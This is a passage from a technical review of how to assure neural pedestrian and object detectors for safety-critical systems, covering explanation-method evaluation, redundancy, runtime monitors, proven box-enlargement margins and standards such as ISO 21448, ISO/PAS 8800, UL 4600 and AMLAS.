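| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |

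D-RISE scores best on all three measures, but on deletion it is only 5% better than plain gradients. The comparison also favours D-RISE because Petsiuk and colleagues calculated deletion and insertion with the same similarity score that D-RISE uses to build its maps, while the other two methods explained only the class probability.

The ranking of explanation methods can depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains YOLOv4's detections on 1,000 COCO images with a method about five times faster than D-RISE. The new method scored best on insertion and one other faithfulness measure, but not on deletion. A supplier that can choose the measure could therefore often present its preferred method as the most faithful.

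Crowded scenes cause a different error, in which an accurate map appears to be poor. Suppose two people stand near a robot arm, and the map correctly highlights one of them as the basis for that person's detection. The test then removes that person from the image, but the highest "person" score hardly changes because the detector still finds the other person. Andres and colleagues fix this by counting only boxes whose IoU with the target exceeds a limit. They tested the fix on two very small collections, 96 images of the workspace and 7 of a battery assembly table.

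Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data. A pedestrian-shaped black hole could lower the score because it looks strange, or it could leave a recognisable outline. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels, how large the removed pieces are and which class's score the test tracks. It also cites studies in which changes too small to see altered an image's saliency map.

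### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned, and found that some explanation methods still produced much the same maps. Those methods were acting rather like edge detectors, which outline the objects in an image without using a trained network. The maps had looked convincing because people expect an explanation to outline the object.

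Petsiuk and colleagues ran this check on D-RISE and report that random weights made its maps unintelligible, which is the desired result. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the check to four gradient-based methods and three detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, with higher scores meaning greater sensitivity to the weights. Every method scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, a newer single-shot detector, and 5 on SSD512. Scores on Faster R-CNN ranged from 1 to 5, partly because some maps had a chequerboard pattern that persisted after randomization.

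They conclude that the detector matters more than the explanation method. But they used only 15 images, and they contradict themselves about SSD. They say in the results section that all the methods pass, but in the conclusion that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. Some of EfficientDet-D0's high scores may also have a technical cause. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods, discards negative signals at each ReLU. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so there the method reduces to plain gradients. The same should happen in YOLO versions that use SiLU, so a result for one YOLO version may not apply to the next.

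Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test images may have caused some of the original failures. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a method may highlight that object whether the network's weights are trained or random, because there is nothing else to highlight. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass a revised test that combines several objects or parts of objects in one image. The objection weakens the case against particular methods, but passing the test still doesn't show that a method explains the trained network correctly, because its maps can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong.

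### Evaluations that only explain correct boxes

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) is the recent evaluation closest to the braking car. It keeps a YOLOv8s model fixed and compares explanations of its pedestrian detections in two domains. Each explanation covers a region three times as wide and as high as the pedestrian's box, so the person fills about a ninth of it at any distance, and the explanation can also attribute the detection to the surroundings. The deletion test removes up to half of this region in 25 steps. The audit interprets only differences between scores, because the absolute values depend on how the test removes pixels.

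The baseline method in this audit is EigenCAM, which computes its map from one layer's activations and doesn't use the final "person" score. The map would be the same even if the detector's last layers handled those activations wrongly.

*EIVE* (2026), which tests its own explanation method on transformer detectors, measures the effects on class confidence and box position separately. This separation is useful because different pixels can determine the two. In one error that Petsiuk and colleagues analysed, an umbrella's handle had made its box too long.

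The pedestrian audit explains only detections that match a real person. *EIVE* explains only boxes with the correct class and with both confidence and IoU above 0.5, and Xiang and colleagues use the same rule for PIEDet. Restricting the evaluation to correct detections keeps wrong ones from distorting the scores, but it leaves out wrong detections and misses, which matter most in an accident investigation, so the scores don't show whether a method can explain a miss. Such an evaluation would cover at most about a third of the people in Mahin and colleagues' night images.

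Many papers still judge an explanation map by whether it falls on the object. *Det-LIME* (2026), which explains detections of marine mammals, reports how much of the map lies inside the true box and whether its brightest pixel does. A program that ignored the network and highlighted the middle of the detector's own box could score well on both. If a detector relied on a cue planted just outside the box, the more faithful map would score lower. *Explaining What Machines See* compares published scores for many methods but notes that the experiments differ too much for a definitive ranking.

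### From single images to general behaviour

Averaging the maps is one way to get from single detections to a general claim. Petsiuk and colleagues aligned the maps for all detections of each class and found that upper bodies mattered more than legs for "person". This fits the occlusion experiment by Henriksson and colleagues, which also measured the size of the effect. But an average can hide rare cases. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a wrong cue that the detector relies on only for wheelchair users will barely change the average map.

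In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) ask under which conditions the detector's output is reliable. They chose safety-relevant input features from the detector's open environment and trained random forests on them to predict YOLOv5's confidence score, the shift of the box's centre and the error in its size. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, one tree might check whether the pedestrian is more than 40 metres away, then whether the contrast is low, and predict a confidence score of 0.4 if both are true.

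The forests predicted confidence reliably only within certain limits, and errors in position and size only when these were small. This is a weakness in a safety case, because large errors are the dangerous ones. The approach still has an advantage over saliency maps, because developers can check its predictions on new images. Like an operational design domain, it also describes conditions that an engineer can name. But the forest only describes when errors occur, and its rules can't include a condition missing from the chosen features.

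Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, in *Patch Shortcuts*, use a simpler, interpretable proxy model for the narrower purpose of finding possible shortcuts. Shortcuts are correlations that a network exploits although they have nothing to do with its task, such as the zebra crossing. Developers can then test each possible shortcut on the original network. The proxy doesn't have to match the network everywhere, so Rudin's objection to inaccurate explanations has less force here. If the network doesn't use a suspected shortcut, developers have wasted only one test. However, they may miss a shortcut that the proxy doesn't share.

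### Concepts and circuits

In concept-based analysis, developers look for a named concept, such as a zebra crossing, in a network's internal values. To test whether a detector relies on crossings, they collect images with and without them and record the values of one layer. They then find the direction that best separates the two groups of values, and calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the "person" score. Suppose two units average 3 and 1 with a crossing, and 1 and 1 without, so the direction involves only the first unit. If the score rises by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in that unit's value, a step toward "crossing" makes the detector more likely to report a person. Developers repeat the calculation on thousands of images to find the share in which such a step raises the score.

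This comes closer to a general claim than a saliency map does, and it identifies what the cue is. But someone has to think of the concept first and choose the example images carefully. If the images with crossings also contain more traffic lights than the others, the direction may represent traffic lights.

Circuit analysis traces how a network's weights build one feature from others. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. An engineer can check this account against the weights. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the car feature across several units that mainly respond to dogs, and this kind of mixing makes single weights hard to interpret. A circuit for "wheel above road" would help an assessor understand one step of a detector, but a claim about missed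 pedestrians would need an account of every way the detection score can fall.

### Detectors with interpretable parts

A detector with built-in prototypes, such as PIEDet, avoids some of these problems because its map is part of the calculation. Xiang and colleagues are still right to test the maps with deletion and insertion, because the matches occur in a late layer, where each value depends on a wide area of the image. A strong match on a pedestrian's chest may therefore depend partly on the road.

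Accuracy no longer seems to be the main obstacle. PIEDet outperformed YOLOv8 even when a separate program cleaned up YOLOv8's input images first. On real haze, YOLOv8 scored 74.6, 73.9 and 63.0 with three such programs, while PIEDet scored 76.0. The lower recall in the X-ray study still means that developers can't assume interpretable parts won't reduce performance. PIEDet also produces only one map per class, so its maps are of little use for finding out why it missed one pedestrian in a group.

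### How much a plausible map is worth

An assessor would expect a good detector to produce a map that highlights a pedestrian's body, but a flawed detector often produces one too. Suppose a sound detector does so for 95% of people, and one that relies partly on zebra crossings does so for 85%. If an assessor initially puts the chance of the flaw at 10%, one reassuring map lowers it only to about 9%, while a map that highlights the crossing raises it to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is likely whenever a wrong cue matters in only a minority of images. Choosing the clearest maps for the safety case makes the reassuring ones even weaker evidence.

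People's preferences are not a much better test. Petsiuk and colleagues showed 32 online workers pairs of D-RISE maps for 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and the much less accurate YOLOv3-Tiny had detected correctly. The workers favoured YOLOv3's map in 50.2% of responses and YOLOv3-Tiny's in 27.4%.

A suspicious map is most useful as a reason to run a test. If maps suggest that the detector relies on crossings, developers can photograph the same people on and off a crossing, in the same light and at the same distance. If the detector finds 95% of them on the crossing but only 80% off it, the developers have confirmed and measured the problem. After retraining, they can repeat the test with new people and places. The safety case can then cite the two recall figures and include the maps to show why the developers ran the test.

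## Can the surrounding system make an opaque detector safe?

A detector that has passed all these tests can still miss someone, and nobody can predict whom. Many designers therefore accept that the detector will sometimes fail and add a simpler part that catches its dangerous errors. The assessor then mainly has to trust the simpler part, which engineers can specify, review and test like other safety software.

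### A checker that doesn't recognise anything

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to collision avoidance. Its "mission layer" is ordinary self-driving software, including its neural detectors. A separate "safety layer" runs a hand-written algorithm on distance measurements from a laser scanner. The algorithm separates points on the ground from points on obstacles, then groups neighbouring obstacle points into objects. The safety layer intervenes if the algorithm finds an obstacle that the mission layer has missed and that the car might hit before it could stop.

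The algorithm can be simple because it solves an easier problem than YOLO does. A car avoids collisions if it stays out of the area that obstacles occupy, so the algorithm doesn't have to classify them and nobody has to define a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person.

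Engineers can also derive a rule for which obstacles the algorithm can detect, which nobody can do for YOLO. Suppose the algorithm finds every obstacle at least 0.004x + 0.02 metres high, where x is the distance in metres. (The constants are invented, but Bansal and colleagues use a rule of this form as an illustration.) It then finds a 10 cm high obstacle from 20 metres away. To stop within that distance, with the delay and braking strength assumed earlier, the car must drive no faster than about 51 km/h.

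Bansal and colleagues tested the design in simulation by making the mission layer miss obstacles on purpose, and report that the safety layer responded predictably. Tests like this don't measure how often the safety layer would intervene unnecessarily. The guarantee depends on stated conditions, such as data always arriving on time, and covers only the existence of obstacles. A laser scanner can't distinguish a red railway signal from a green one, so a detector used to read signals needs a different kind of check.

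### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between two channels and lower the ASIL of one or both. They can split an ASIL D requirement into B and B, into C and A, or into D and QM, where QM ("quality management") means that ordinary quality processes are enough. Each channel must be able to meet the requirement by itself, and the two must be independent enough that no single cause can disable both and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. A camera and a laser scanner that share a power supply or processor would need further protection. Engineers still have to integrate the two channels at the original ASIL. IEC 61508 has a similar rule, under which two sufficiently independent elements can together count as one level higher.

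Splitting the ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements doesn't help a detector much, because ASIL B still calls for a specification and reviews that a neural network can't have. Splitting it into D and QM is more useful, because the detector then needs no ASIL for this requirement. The checker must meet the full ASIL D, so it has to be good enough to prevent the accident alone, and few checkers for camera images are.

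### Two channels that each miss 1%

Redundancy is attractive because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, together they miss only 0.01% (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But if both channels miss the same pedestrians, together they still miss 1%, and adding the second channel doesn't reduce the number missed.

Two detectors can fail together even if they share only the scene. Suppose 5% of encounters are difficult, and each detector misses 20% of the people in those encounters and nobody in the rest. Each then misses 1% overall. Even if their misses within the difficult encounters are independent, both miss the same person 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2% of the time, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent across all encounters.

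Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express this with the correlation ρ between the two channels' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. If each channel fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about ρp + p². For p = 1%:

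| Correlation of errors | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 1% |

A correlation of just 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate. Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations between pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 for letters and up to 0.74 for photographs when both networks were trained on the same data. Training them on separate data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. At such correlations, a second channel would catch only between a quarter and two fifths of what the first one misses.

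These were simple classifiers, so the figures may not hold for YOLO. Developers can measure the overlap for their own pair of detectors by counting the labelled objects that both miss. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, though the errors were still far from independent. A camera and a laser scanner differ much more than two views do. Darkness hampers the camera but not the scanner, which supplies its own light, while heavy fog can affect both.

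Independence would also reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing directly that a system fails less than once in a million encounters takes three million encounters without a failure. With two independent channels, developers would only have to show that each fails less than once in a thousand. That takes about 3,700 encounters per channel without a failure for both claims to hold with 95% confidence. But developers would first have to show that the channels are independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

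### Four YOLOs instead of one

An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors. In *Risk-aware Real-time Object Detection*, Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson (2022) built one designed to focus mainly on dangerous errors. They trained 30 copies of YOLOv3 on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, each from different random starting weights. They rated every confusion between two classes by how often it happened, how often a city car would meet the object and how serious the consequences would be. Three confusions exceeded the acceptable risk: motorbikes taken for cars, motorbikes taken for bicycles, and buses taken for cars.

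For each of these, they trained 21 more models with a loss that penalised that confusion more heavily. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best, then chose four models from a shortlist of eight and set the weight of each model's output for each class. The goals were low remaining risk and a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. The ensembles scored at least 0.69, while the best ordinary model scored below 0.59.

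The gain is large, but the comparison is between an ensemble of four models and a single model. Alpizar Santana and colleagues give no score for an ensemble of four ordinarily trained models, so the risk-aware training may have contributed little to the F1 score. Their risk measure also covers only confusions between classes, so a pedestrian whom every model misses adds nothing to it, even though that is the worst error for a car that must brake.

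Running more models also slows detection. On a desktop workstation, one model took 0.137 seconds per image and four took 0.527. A car at 50 km/h would travel 1.9 metres between processed images with one model and 7.3 metres with four. Alpizar Santana and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and expect that optimisation could shorten these times. The models also share an architecture and a dataset, so many of their errors probably coincide, judging by the classifier experiments.

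### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor checks a detector while it operates and can trigger a safe reaction, such as handing control to the pilot. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on a small YOLOv5 model that finds runways. They trained the model on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the model missed the runway, placed a false box, or placed a box whose overlap with the true one (IoU) was below 0.7.

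The monitor for operating conditions uses fixed rules, which engineers can verify, to check whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the approach cone for which the detector was designed. The monitor for unfamiliar images measures four properties, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects any image with a value that was very rare in training. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, also has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. During development, the activation monitor stores the ranges of the numbers that the detector's last layer before the output produces for correct detections. In operation, it rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside all the stored ranges.

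The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of rejected images on which the detector really was wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
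| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors cut the share of undetected errors by almost half, but mostly by rejecting many images. If a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of its rejections would be justified, so two of the three do barely better than chance on this test. With all three, the system rejects 41% of the images, and the detector is still wrong on about 18% of those it accepts. Dario and colleagues conclude that systems with such monitors aren't available often enough for safety-critical use.

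The monitor for unfamiliar images did much better on corrupted images. Under the strongest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected all of those. The activation monitor caught few of these errors, amounting to 4.7% of all images. In heavy fog, the monitor for unfamiliar images again caught nearly all errors, but it also rejected 94% of the images on which the detector was right. Rejecting fog is arguably correct, since the detector's operational design domain allows only clear daylight. The monitor is useful for enforcing that domain, but it doesn't find the errors that happen within it.

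### Predicting a missed person

When the detector misses a person, it produces no box for a check to examine. Tracking software can help only if the detector found the person earlier, because otherwise there is no track. Willers and colleagues point out that a pedestrian probably doesn't vanish within a few milliseconds, so a box that suddenly disappears is suspicious.

Geometry can also expose false boxes. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A box whose lower edge is 75 pixels below the horizon belongs to something 1.5 × 1,000/75 = 20 metres away. If the box is 85 pixels high, the object is 1.7 metres tall, which fits a pedestrian. If the box is 15 pixels high, the object is 30 centimetres tall, and a plausibility check might delete the box. The check is a few lines of readable code, but it would also delete a correct box around someone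 lying on the road.

To catch people the detector didn't box, a monitor has to use the whole image or the detector's internal values. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. It converts YOLOv8's internal feature maps and the output of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, into two vectors of 64 numbers each. Training makes the angle between the vectors small when YOLOv8 finds everyone and large when it misses someone, so a large angle triggers a warning.

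On COCO photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of all people at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The monitor was then set to raise false alarms on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people. With three monitors for unfamiliar inputs, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%, so most misses evidently occur in images that look normal. Some of the gain may come from rejecting images of crowds, in which YOLOv8 is likely to miss at least one person, but a monitor that used DINO alone reached only 69.1%, so the detector's internal values must have helped.

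The monitor was less useful on unfamiliar images. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, it raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six new kinds of image, including cartoons and tattoos, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of image as well, but its results contradict this. The monitor also has to run a second large network on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave the delay this causes to future work.

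Misses often last for many frames, so a monitor might do better if it tracked the detector's internal values over time. *TRIM* (2026) describes such a monitor for detectors that use laser scanners, and it doesn't require any change to the detector.

### Enlarging the box by a proven amount

If the detector finds the object but places the box badly, ordinary code can correct the error by enlarging the box. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) proves how much the predicted box must be enlarged to guarantee that it covers the true box, provided that the IoU of the two boxes is at least α.

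The worst case has only one dimension. Let the true box have width l, and let the predicted box have the same height but cover only the leftmost part of it, with width αl. The overlap is then the whole predicted box and the union is the whole true box, so the IoU is exactly α. The program enlarges the predicted box around its centre, which is αl/2 from the left edge. To reach the right edge of the true box, the enlarged box must extend l − αl/2 from that centre instead of αl/2. The necessary factor is therefore

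k = (l − αl/2) / (αl/2) = (2 − α)/α.

For α = 0.5, k is 3. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box covers only the left 20, tripling the predicted box's width makes it run from 20 pixels left of the person to exactly the person's right edge.

No other position of the boxes needs a larger factor. The overlap must cover at least a share α of the true box's area, so the true box can be at most 1/α times as wide as the overlap, and reaches that limit only if their heights are equal. The same argument applies to height. If the predicted box extends beyond the overlap, enlarging it by k covers everything that enlarging the overlap by k would.

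Schuster and colleagues compared the proven factor with what YOLOv5s needed for the width of cars in simulated street scenes:

| Minimum IoU | Proven factor | Largest factor needed | Average factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The average box needed almost no enlargement, but a few needed an enlargement fairly close to the proven limit. Conformal margins are usually smaller because they only have to cover a chosen share of objects. The program can also use a smaller factor if the path-planning software already keeps a fixed distance from every box. Schuster and colleagues reduce the factor from 3 to 2.87 for a 50 cm buffer on each side and a car up to 7.43 metres across (the diagonal of the largest car German law allows). For a pedestrian at most 1 metre across, the same formula gives a factor of 2.

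The proof assumes, without showing, that the IoU never falls below α. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the IoU is 0 and no enlargement of the box is enough. Formal proofs could establish that assumption only for tiny changes to individual images. The result also assumes upright rectangular boxes and labels that contain the whole object. It gives a safety case a precise link between the detector's accuracy and the margin the car must keep, which an assessor can check on paper. How often the IoU falls below α remains an open question.

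### When the safeguard is the hazard

Every safeguard that can stop a vehicle can also stop it unnecessarily, which is itself a hazard. Adding channels makes unnecessary stops more likely if any one channel can trigger the brakes. The figures in the table are for detectors that each miss 1% of real obstacles and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, with all errors independent.

| Rule for braking | Misses | False alarms |
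|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two detectors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two detectors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Splitting integrity levels between two channels involves the same trade-off. It makes sense to divide the requirement to brake for a pedestrian between them, because either channel can meet it. But either channel can also brake needlessly, so a laser checker that can apply the brakes alone needs high integrity for avoiding false alarms too. Even a simple checker can fail at this, for example by mistaking drifting steam for a wall. Voting among three detectors reduces both missed pedestrians and needless braking, but only to the extent that the detectors' errors are independent.

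Monitors add their own false alarms. At 30 frames per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of frames would raise 90 false alarms a minute. Designers can require ten rejections in a row before the car reacts, which filters out isolated false alarms but delays braking by a third of a second. This doesn't filter out persistent false alarms, such as those caused by the lighting on a particular street.

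Designers can reduce the harm by choosing a milder reaction. After a warning, the car might slow down, alert the driver or, as Willers and colleagues suggest, rely more on its other sensors. Designers can also restrict the safeguard to dangerous errors. *Perception Simplex* considers only obstacles that the car could hit before stopping. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a missed object would lead to a collision.

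A harder objection is that many monitors are themselves learned. The monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues is a neural network with no more of a specification than YOLOv8, and it depends on another large network. Willers and colleagues note that an attacker could deceive a network that detects attacks, so developers would have to argue for its robustness as well. The activation monitor for runways uses simple comparisons, but the numbers it compares have no meaning that an engineer could review. Designers can reply that a learned monitor is worth having if it catches even some of the detector's errors, and that they can measure how many it catches. That justifies adding a monitor, but not giving it the integrity level that the detector couldn't reach.

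How well a safeguard works therefore depends heavily on the machine. A robot arm that stops when its monitor signals uncertainty loses a few seconds of production, so its designers can tolerate many false alarms. An aircraft can't stop, but its crew can break off the landing and try again. A car on a motorway has no equally safe reaction, so its safeguards have to miss far fewer failures and raise far fewer false alarms.

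## What do the newer standards and regulators ask for instead?

Developers who put safeguards around a detector still have to argue that the whole system is safe enough. Under the established standards, this argument should trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning derives functions from data instead of requirements. Newer standards therefore call for arguments based on the detector's training images, measured limits on its errors, and monitoring after release.

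### ISO 21448: how many misses are acceptable?

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies in road vehicles. Developers look for weaknesses in the detector and the conditions that expose them. In the braking car, the weakness might be a poor response to low contrast, and the triggering condition might be a grey coat at dusk. Developers reduce known dangers by retraining the detector, adding a sensor or restricting where the car may drive. They also have to search for dangers nobody has thought of, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

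ISO 21448 applies to more detectors than ISO 26262's integrity levels (ASILs) do. The hands-off driving feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed received no ASIL under ISO 26262, partly because the dangerous situation is rare. The initial rating under ISO 21448 does not depend on rarity, so developers must evaluate the remaining risk if a failure could injure someone and the driver could not always prevent it.

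ISO 21448 does not say how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers can use to set a limit:

- The system is at least as good as the one it replaces.
- Its benefits outweigh the new risks it creates.
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to people's natural risk of death.

These principles can lead to different conclusions. Suppose automatic braking prevents 100 serious injuries a year across a fleet and causes five by braking unnecessarily. Its benefits clearly outweigh its risks, but if a cheap radar sensor would prevent four of those five injuries, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

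Developers then turn the limit into targets for testing. Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher takes three million kilometres without an event, which 100 cars driving eight hours a day at 50 km/h would cover in 75 days. A limit on deaths would be much harder to test. The US has roughly one road death per 130 million kilometres driven, so the same fleet would need almost 27 years without a death to show that it does no worse.

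### ISO/PAS 8800: tracing requirements to images

ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so developers of a pedestrian detector may have to follow all three. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full International Standard needs but must convert or withdraw within six years.

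Developers derive requirements for the AI system from several sources, including desirable properties such as robustness, an analysis of possible errors, and weaknesses found in operation. Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this for software that checks whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The table pairs some of their requirements with invented counterparts for the braking car.

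| Starting point | Requirement for the road check | Possible requirement for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% in light to moderate rain or fog | Recall falls by less than 1% in the same weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% correct by day and night, with at most one false result in ten hours | At least 99% of pedestrians found by the time 19 metres remain |
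| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas | Recall differs by at most 2% between adults, children and wheelchair users |
| Error analysis | If confidence drops below 0.80, the car requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds | If a monitor predicts a missed person, the car slows within 100 milliseconds |

The numbers are not from the standard, and they show how hard such requirements are to write. Abbaspour and colleagues require the road check to produce a result at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 false results in that time, but the same requirement allows only one. The two limits are compatible only if a long run of false results counts as a single error, which the requirement doesn't specify. The confidence threshold of 0.80 would also need a calibrated score.

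ISO/PAS 8800 also has developers link every safety requirement to requirements for the dataset, much as Salay and Czarnecki proposed. The links must work in both directions, so an assessor could start from the requirement about wheelchair users and find the images collected for it, or start from a batch of images and find out why the developers collected them.

Developers test the detector both alone and as part of the car, then monitor it after release. If they modify it, for example by retraining it on 500 new images, they must have the new version approved before it goes back into operation.

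### UL 4600: a safety case with prompts

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600 in 2020 and revised it in 2023. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't apply to the braking car, which has a human driver, but it would apply if the same detector were used in a robotaxi.

The standard requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case has to address, including known pitfalls. For a pedestrian detector, these include unusual postures, clothing and mobility aids. Developers can leave out many of the items if they justify it. They don't have to use a particular design method or reach a set accuracy. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and well supported.

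UL 4600 emphasizes safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case. Suppose one claim is that the detector never loses a pedestrian within 30 metres for more than five frames in a row. The operator can check this continuously by comparing the camera's detections with those of a laser scanner. A run of eight missed frames would disprove the claim even if nobody was hurt, and the developers would have to correct the detector or the argument. This check works only if the other sensor detects the pedestrians that the camera misses.

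### AMLAS, stage by stage

Unlike UL 4600, which covers a whole vehicle, AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*) covers only the learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021 as free guidance with no official status. For each of its six stages, it describes the work to do and the documents to produce, and gives a template for that part of the safety argument. The figures below for the braking car are invented.

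During scoping, developers use the safety requirements of the whole system to decide what the detector has to contribute. If the car must stop for pedestrians at up to 50 km/h, the detector must find them while they are still at least 19 metres away. Developers also describe the operating conditions and the software around the detector, such as a tracker that can bridge short gaps in detection.

Developers have to translate the detector's task into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. For example, the detector might have to find 95% of pedestrians 19 to 40 metres away in single frames, never miss the same person in more than five consecutive frames, and do both in rain. Developers also have to justify their choice of requirements. If the tracker can bridge only three missed frames, a detector that misses someone for five frames could meet this requirement and still leave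 the car unsafe.

**Data.** Developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the images. Photographs of desert roads have little relevance to a car sold in Norway. A dataset with no children is incomplete, one with badly drawn bounding boxes is inaccurate, and one with 50,000 images of adults and 40 of children is unbalanced. They divide the images into a set for training, a set for their own tests and a set for verification. The people training the model must not see the verification set.

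In the learning stage, the team trains candidate models, chooses one, and records the reasons for its choices of architecture, loss and settings. An assessor can then ask, for instance, why the team chose a model with higher precision but lower recall, though the record doesn't explain how the detector recognises people.

During **verification**, people sufficiently independent of the training team check the model against its requirements, using the reserved images and, where possible, formal proofs. If the model fails, the developers return to an earlier stage. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes on the same images, the verification set gradually becomes another training set.

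In the deployment stage, the developers integrate the detector into the car and test it in realistic scenarios. They also plan how the system will handle wrong outputs and detect when an assumption from the first stage no longer holds.

The templates make gaps easy to find because each claim needs evidence, but they don't determine whether 95% was the right figure. A team could complete all six stages with a requirement of 60%, and an assessor would have to notice that the team had translated the system's requirements incorrectly.

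### ISO/IEC TR 5469: classes of use and technology

For industry in general, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a detector to it. Its main contribution is to classify AI systems in two ways.

One classification groups AI by how it affects safety. A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes automatically is in the most critical group. It may move to a less critical group if a laser checker meets the whole braking requirement and the detector can't interfere with the checker.

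The other classification has three classes of technology. Engineers can develop class I systems under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for the gaps. Class III covers systems for which they can't identify such methods. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five meaningful inputs, might qualify for class I. A YOLO pedestrian detector clearly does not. Whether it belongs in class II depends on whether tests, monitors and data requirements together make up for the missing specification, which the report doesn't settle.

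ISO and IEC designed the successor, TS 22440, to turn these ideas into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. As a technical specification, it too ranks below a full International Standard. It matters mainly for robots and industrial machinery, where assessors otherwise rely on IEC 61508 and its entry discouraging AI.

### Aviation: guidance first, the standard later

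The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The guidance adds "learning assurance" to the usual process. Applicants must show that their data represents the operating conditions, that training was controlled, and that the model performs as well on new data as their tests suggest. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment.

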